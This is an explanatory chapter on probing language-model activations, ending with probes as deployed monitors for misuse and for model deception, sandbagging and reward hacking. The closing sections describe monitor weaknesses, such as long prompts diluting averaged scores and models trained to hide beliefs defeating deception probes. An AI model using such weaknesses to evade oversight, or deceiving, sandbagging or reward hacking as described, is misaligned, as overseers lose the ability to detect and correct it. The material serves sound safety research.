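A second experiment shows why a probe's accuracy, like an attribution, needs to be compared with that of an untrained network. On handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels had an error of about 8%. Probes on the layers of a network with random weights reduced the error to 2%, because random nonlinear features can make classes easier to separate.

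### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

In the board game Othello, players place black or white discs and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty.

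The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, not much better than the 27–29% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had error as low as 1.7%, against 25–26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They marked each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move, so that a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. They tested their probes on 1,000 held-out games and set the results beside those for the earlier labels:

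| Probe and labels | Accuracy at the first layer probed | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × s = 1, so black discs are at (m, s) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. The linear probe's 75% is about what it would get by recognising empty tiles, which make up roughly half the board over a game, and guessing the colour of the rest.

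The activations did contain the colours, as the nonlinear probe indicated, but the probe was doing part of the calculation. The "mine" and "yours" directions are closer to what the model itself uses. When Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Linear decodability doesn't guarantee that a model uses the information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer version of the model did not use the board to choose moves, even though the board was linearly decodable.

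When a linear probe fails, the first thing to try is a different label. A nonlinear probe is justified if there is a specific reason to expect the property to depend on a combination of features, and if the nonlinear probe beats the linear one on the trained network but not on a random network. It is also appropriate when the question is only whether information is present, as in an audit for private data. Extra flexibility doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), nonlinear probes for true and false statements did worse than logistic regression.

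Structural probes are for properties that are relations rather than categories. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the best-known one in 2019 to test whether a layer encodes a sentence's grammatical tree. It learns a matrix B so that the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² between two words matches the number of steps between them in the tree, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the layer's vectors for those words. In "The dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" to "barked", so the squared distance should be 1 for each of those pairs and 2 between "the" and "barked". Placing the three words at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives exactly these squared distances.

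### Reusing a probe on a related model

Developers often release several models trained from the same base model, and retraining probes for each one takes labelled data and time. In October 2026, Tsatsos tested whether retraining is necessary by training probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applying them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, and the other was the chat model made by the base model's developer.

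AUROC showed no sign of a large drop. On XSTest, it changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 for the chat models. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. However, the uncertainty intervals on XSTest include losses of a few hundredths, and all the distilled models came from one recipe.

Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe can still work after such a rotation because its score changes only when an activation moves along the probe's weight vector. In the worked example with direction (2, 1), adding (1, −2) to the point (3, 0) moves it to (4, −2), but the score stays at 6 because the change is 2 − 2 = 0. If rotation were the only change and the classes were equal round clouds, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 82–86% for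 the distilled models. Tsatsos's probes kept 88–98%. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe on the new model.

How well a probe transfers between a base model and its post-trained version also depends on token position. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this in six base models and their post-trained versions, using the task of telling human-written from AI-written German texts. He measured separation as the distance between the two classes' average scores, in standard deviations. At the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe between versions reduced separation by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last prompt position, where the model forms its answer, the average reduction in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9. For normally distributed scores, a fall in separation from 2 to 1 lowers AUROC from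 0.92 to 0.76. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a prompt without chat formatting, so his good results may not extend to a probe placed where a chat model begins its reply.

Models from different families don't share a coordinate system, so a probe trained on one must be translated before it is used on another. Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and found the rotation that best lined up the activations. Across six models from four families, difference-of-means probes for properties of the input kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. The AUROC of a sycophancy probe, trained to detect whether the model changed its answer to suit the user, fell from 0.78 to 0.71, partly because the models didn't give in on the same prompts. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead translates the activations of several models into one shared space, where a single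 set of probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on four models, against 0.963 for probes trained on each model separately. Alpman and Altun still recommend retraining the probe whenever the original labelled texts are available, because retraining takes little compute and usually works better.

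## Testing what a probe's accuracy means

A probe's high score on new data can be interpreted in three ways. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, with little contribution from the network. The information may be decodable from the layer. Or the model may use the information, so that removing it would change the output. These interpretations need different tests, and a probe can pass every test while tracking a property other than the one its labels name.

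In the toy network, the input variable that a probe decodes most accurately has no effect on the output. If all eight inputs are equally likely, a probe that reads the hidden layer, (h1, h2), recovers x3 with 100% accuracy because h2 is a copy of x3. But setting h2 to 0 leaves y unchanged on every input. A probe for x1 can use only h1, which is 1 when x1 or x2 is on. On the two inputs where h1 = 0, x1 must be off. On the other six, x1 is on in four, so the best guess is "on". The probe is therefore right on 2 + 4 = 6 of the 8 inputs, or 75%. Yet x1 can change the output, since switching it on raises y from 0 to 2 whenever x2 is off.

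### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, using activations from the language model ELMo. Each activation vector has 1,024 numbers, so even a linear probe has about 46,000 weights. They trained the probe on about 950,000 labelled words.

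A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label. If "dog" is assigned the label "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data has that label. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
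|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so the extra capacity mostly went into memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to restrain probes, but it didn't improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, but doesn't prove that it did.

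Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was about as accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network makes individual words easy to recognise, and that probes on it get their accuracy that way.

Critics object to the way control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task, so the task is best solved by pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments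 in the same paper suggested the opposite. The results probably conflict because activations encode which word they came from, so success on the control task isn't due to the probe alone.

A control task works only if the training and test data share something the probe can memorise. If every input is a new sentence, random labels can't carry over from training to test, so the analyst has to look for something else that recurs, such as a template or a position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control,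 by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for the probes on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for those on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Description length and random networks

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block has t₁ labels, each with K possible values, and costs log₂K bits per label. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far, and use its predictions to compress the next block:

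L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(correct label | probe trained on earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 100 labels with two possible values, sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If a probe trained on the first 10 examples gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the second block takes 30 × 0.152 = 4.6 bits. If a probe trained on the first 40 gives each correct label 0.95, the third takes 60 × 0.074 = 4.4 bits, for a total of 19 bits. On a harder task, the two probes might give only 0.5 and 0.7, for a total of 10 + 30 + 30.9 = 70.9 bits. Probes trained on all 100 examples could still reach the same accuracy on both tasks.

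The other version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a probe that works only with many precisely set weights requires more bits. The first version is easier to run because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing subsets of the data.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, before any context enters, the probe was 96.3% accurate on the control task and 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech. But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 302 kilobits for the control task and 173 for the real one. Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy on this layer gave the wrong order eight times, and ranking them by description length never did.

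They also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. For parts of speech, the first layer scored 97.8% in the trained network and 95.7% in the random one, while the embeddings alone scored 91.3%. Random layers still mix neighbouring words into each activation, which is enough to help a probe. The gap is clearer in description length, which was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one. But description length can still mislead. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network's second layer than for the trained one's.

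A random network is the most useful baseline because it needs no new labels. An analyst can repeat the comparison with many random copies to make it the kind of hypothesis test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

### Models encode what their task doesn't need

Passing these tests supports the claim that information is decodable. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether decodable information is necessarily information the model needs. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on a sample of the same size with mixed tenses.

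A probe then had to tell present from past tense in new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For one encoder, the probe scored 82.8% when the encoder had been trained only on the past tense and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which are still above chance and nearly equal.

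In an artificial version, the encoder had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance. Smaller encoders kept less information about it, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information. A probe's failure can therefore be more informative than its success, but only if the analyst has first tried other labels, as the Othello experiments showed.

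### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a model uses information, a researcher has to intervene. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and let the model finish its computation. If w is the weight vector of a linear probe, this removes its direction from an activation h:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

If w = (2, 1) and h = (3, 0), then w·h = 6 and ‖w‖² = 5, so h′ = (3 − 2.4, 0 − 1.2) = (0.6, −1.2). The probe's score for h′ is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the removal gives every other activation a score of 0 too.

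Removing one probe's directions is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually predict the property from another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a new probe on the remaining representation, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

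Any damage to the activations might hurt the model, so the experiment included two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second gives the model the property's true labels and retrains its output layer. If performance doesn't recover, the removal must have destroyed other information as well.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. Before anything was removed, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy, because in these runs its input included the word it was predicting.

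| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information harmed the model's performance far more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the last step of the computation uses that information. A probe could easily decode where a phrase starts, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

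The dependency result is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Adding the true labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, compared with 97.3% for parts of speech.

In the toy network, removing the direction of h2, which encodes x3, does not change y on any input. Removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns y into h1 − h2, an average change of 1.25 over the eight inputs. Removing x3's direction therefore changes y less than removing an arbitrary direction, as expected when information is decodable but not used.

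### What ablation misses and what it destroys

In the toy network, x1 can't be removed without collateral damage, because the only direction that carries it, h1, also carries x2. On the input (0, 1, 0), x1 is off, so removing it should make no difference, but setting h1 to 0 lowers y from 2 to 0.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured this damage by rerunning three of the BERT experiments. With INLP, random removal hurt more than targeted removal in two of the three. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. For dependencies this meant 41 directions where INLP had removed 779:

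| Dependency information in BERT | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |

The original accuracy was 94.1%, so the apparent effect shrank from 85 points to 15, but only the smaller effect passes the random-direction control. LEACE, a related method proven to remove all linearly decodable information, gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less computation, but they warn that a few extreme activations can distort the class averages.

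Removal can also leave too much behind, because all these methods erase only what a linear probe can find. In the Othello example, where a disc's colour depends on the product of two features, the average activations for black and white are identical, so mean projection would have no direction to remove. The colour would remain fully available to any later nonlinear layer. Elazar and colleagues saw something similar in BERT. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

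In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use separate "validation" probes to score an intervention on both problems. Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changed another property. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a comparison between two tasks.) When the intervention is meant to remove a property with two values, completeness is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the validation probe's probability for one value. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after the removal, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

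They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". The interventions were meant to change how BERT represented the number of the subject without affecting the number of the nearer noun, "keys". On the last layer, INLP, which erases the difference between singular and plural, had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite value, such as from singular to plural. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, and at most settings it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time.

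Part of the gap may be an artefact. An English noun is always singular or plural, so erasing number produces activations that no sentence could, and the validation probes were never trained on anything like them. Even so, there is a reason to prefer flipping a property to erasing it, because the rest of the model was never trained on such activations either. No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear interventions did better in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did better in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B and reports full completeness for a newer method.

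A null result therefore needs more support than a positive one. It may mean that the model doesn't use the property, that the removal was incomplete, or that the model had already used the property in an earlier layer. The last explanation may apply to phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict and removed information about where phrases start from layers 5 and 7, accuracy fell only slightly.

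### Contrast-consistent search

A direction that passes every test described so far may still represent a property other than the one the researcher had in mind. This problem is most serious for truth, because researchers want to know what a model represents as true even on questions they can't answer themselves, and they have no labels for those questions.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It takes the activations for both and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability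 of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises the two probabilities for not adding up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises uncertain answers. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas answering 0.5 to everything gives a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and kept the better one.

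Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after correcting for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test, closer to the method's purpose, put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

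Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it has more than ten words, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the feature is present, and do the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible.

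The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They took film reviews that CCS could classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

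Two simpler methods made the same mistakes, including one that just takes the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations. This suggests that CCS finds whatever is most prominent in those differences and that its logical constraints contribute little to the result. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

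Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that future unsupervised methods will have the same difficulty, because a simulated character's beliefs are as logically consistent as the model's own knowledge. Their experiments don't rule out that CCS works on data without a strong distractor, but a user without labels can't tell whether a dataset contains one.

### When two properties share the same labels

If two properties agree on every training example, a probe trained with labels could still have learned either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. His secret-bit game is an example because truth and the prescribed answer differ only on rival trials. Each prompt in the game sets a new code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to write.

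On rival trials, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, averaged over three training runs of the deceptive Gemma-2-9B model. The prescribed answer on these trials is the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. The ally-trained probe therefore had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and its low AUROC for the truth does not by itself show that the model had hidden or erased the truth. Suppose a probe scores two trials with a true bit of 1 at 0.1 and 0.7, and two with a true bit of 0 at 0.6 and 0.9. Of the four pairs with one trial of each kind, one is in the right order for the truth, an AUROC of 0.25, and the other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, an AUROC of 0.75.

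Ally-only training doesn't always have this result. Two other models ended up giving rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. The training data doesn't determine which property the probe will track.

The mixed probe, trained on both kinds of trial, scored 1.000 in all three runs. But it had labelled rival trials to learn from and more data (about 700 examples instead of 350), and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal amounts of data. So we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties.

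In a second experiment, which involved no deceptive training, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on ally trials for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once under another prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, which suggests that the low scores did not come from prompts inverting the model's representation of truth. Under one prompt, the new and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials.

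Freezing a probe isn't always better. When models had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities in the prompt, a frozen mixed probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores together.

He limits his conclusions to a single game with one-token answers. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy of it rather than something the model concluded. In the version where one model had to infer the bit, a mixed probe's accuracy was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in that version. He doesn't claim that aliasing explains the failures of truth probes in other studies. His remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which may be unavailable to someone monitoring a model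 that has never been caught deceiving.

He also doesn't claim that the models use the direction his best probe found. Adding it to the activations of the deceptive Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that had merely been instructed to deceive, the ally-trained direction shifted answers much more than the mixed one, although it was worse at identifying the truth.

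### The order in which to run the tests

The first three steps need only activations and labels, and are enough to support a claim that a layer encodes some property. The last two require changing activations partway through a run. The step that identifies the property comes before ablation because otherwise we may attribute a real effect on the output to the wrong property.

1. Train the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If it does as well there, the trained layer's score is no evidence that the network learned the property.
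2. Give random labels to whatever recurs between the training and test data, such as words or positions, and compute selectivity or description length. If the probe also does well on the random labels, use a smaller probe.
3. List the other properties that agree with the labels in the training data, and test the probe on examples where they differ. If its score follows one of the others, collect training data that separates them and start again.
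4. Remove the property with mean projection or LEACE, and train a new probe to confirm that it has gone. Compare the change in the model's output with the effect of removing as many random directions, and check that restoring the true labels undoes the damage.
5. If removal has no effect, flip the property instead of erasing it, and repeat the test at earlier layers, before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

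## Using probes to monitor deployed language models

A monitor checks a model's conversations for harm, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack or the model deceiving its user. A probe used as a monitor doesn't have to pass the ablation tests in the last section, because it only has to flag the right conversations, whether or not the model uses the property the probe detects. But it has to work on real traffic, which differs from any training set and contains very few harmful conversations.

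### Why probes are cheap, and how two-stage systems use them

The model already computes its activations to reply, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the amount for a linear probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. It needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters over the same token takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

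A good separate model is usually more accurate than a probe, so developers combine the two. The probe scores all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check, usually a language model that reads the text. A flag from the probe only triggers this second check, so developers can set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues built such a system at Anthropic to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores each token as the model writes, and averages over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. The training labels cover whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, so the training loss gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. This lets the probe give the harmless opening a low score. Flagged exchanges go to a version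 of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

In December 2025 the system ran alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations for a second look, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. The system used 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous classifiers, compared with 27.8% for a two-stage system whose first stage was a small language model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the compute for serving Claude Opus 4.0.

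Google DeepMind applies two thresholds to a probe's score (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Prompts that score below the lower threshold count as harmless, and those above the upper count as harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classifies only the prompts in between. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty intervals were wide.

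### Base rates, and why AUROC hides them

Suppose 100 of one million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful ones (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It flags 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 90 of about 1,090 flags, or 8%, are correct (its precision). Blocking every flagged conversation would therefore mostly affect innocent users.

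The same probe is very useful as a first stage, because the second stage then has to process only 1,090 conversations instead of a million. If the second stage flags 95% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 10 harmless conversations remain, so 90% of the final flags are correct. In practice the second stage will probably clear fewer harmless ones, because the harmless conversations that the probe flags tend to look harmful. Improving the second stage can't recover the 10 harmful conversations that the probe missed, because they never reach it.

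AUROC doesn't reveal any of this, because it averages over all possible thresholds and a monitor uses only the strictest. Consider two probes:

- Probe A scores 90% of harmful conversations above every harmless one and ranks the other 10% at random. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- Probe B scores every harmful conversation above 95% of the harmless ones and below the other 5%. Its AUROC is also 0.95.

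At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, probe A catches 90% of the harmful conversations and probe B catches none. Probe B starts to catch them only when the threshold is low enough to flag about 50,000 harmless conversations in a million.

Anyone judging a monitor should therefore ask for:

- **Recall at a false-positive rate the system can afford.** This is often 0.1% or less.
- **The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and the number of conversations behind it.** If the true rate is 0.1%, a test on 3,000 harmless conversations will still show no false alarms about 5% of the time.
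- **The unit.** A rate of 0.1% per message becomes 4.9% per conversation over 50 messages, if the errors are independent.
- **The data used to set the threshold.** A threshold set on the test data makes the monitor look better than it is.
- **The share of traffic escalated, and the precision at the expected base rate.**

### Cyber-misuse prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate security work involves similar questions. The training set had 3,175 examples, almost all short single prompts. The test sets included very long prompts, in which the request came before, after or between whole code repositories. Harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

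| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to the maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
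| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The failures come from pooling: as in the earlier four-token example, a mean dilutes a brief signal and a maximum reacts to a single stray token. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over every run of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. Suppose a prompt has a million tokens, the 1,000 tokens of the attack score +5, and all the others score −1. The mean over the whole prompt is −0.99, but the highest average over 10 tokens is 5. One stray token at +5 in a harmless prompt gives only (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4. (The real probe also weights the tokens within each run.)

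Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, with only 1.3% of long attacks missed, but it took 22 times as much computation. The usual kind of test would not have revealed the problem, because the ordinary attention probe was among the best designs on public datasets where the training and test data matched.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. The selected probe would still flag 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts (0.7%), and Flash would flag 3,000. With the same weighting, the probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The probe missed more attacks that developed over several turns (26% against 14%) but flagged fewer legitimate security questions (7% against 14%). These results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

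### Strategic deception

Detecting deception by the model itself is harder, partly because researchers have few real examples to train on. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team paired simple factual statements with a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then trained logistic regression to tell which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply detect whether the statement was true. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

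The headline result was a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a replication by the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) found that recall fell to 73.2% after they corrected an error in setting the threshold. The method averages the token scores in each reply, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages across harmless replies. The released code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across replies. Suppose 95 harmless replies each have 100 tokens scoring 0.1, and another five each have 5 tokens scoring 0.9. The high scores make up only 0.3% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile is 0.1. A threshold just above that flags all five short replies, which is 5% of the total instead of the intended 1%.

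Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on 13 models that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. These models stated the belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85 on models of the same kind that had only been told to lie, but 0.52, about the same as guessing, on the models trained to hide something. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the threshold was badly placed for the trained models.

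A probe trained this way may also be detecting pretence instead of deception. This is another case where two properties share the same labels. Natarajan and colleagues note that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. They measured an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, with the original prompts on Gemma 2 9B, for questions the model could answer correctly but was under pressure to lie about.

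### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key. In September 2026, Leon Bergen and colleagues at the company Goodfire announced probes for it in *Models know when they're reward hacking*. They used simple synthetic code examples to find a difference-of-means direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking. To find out what the direction represents, they looked for ordinary web text that activates it strongly. One such passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests.

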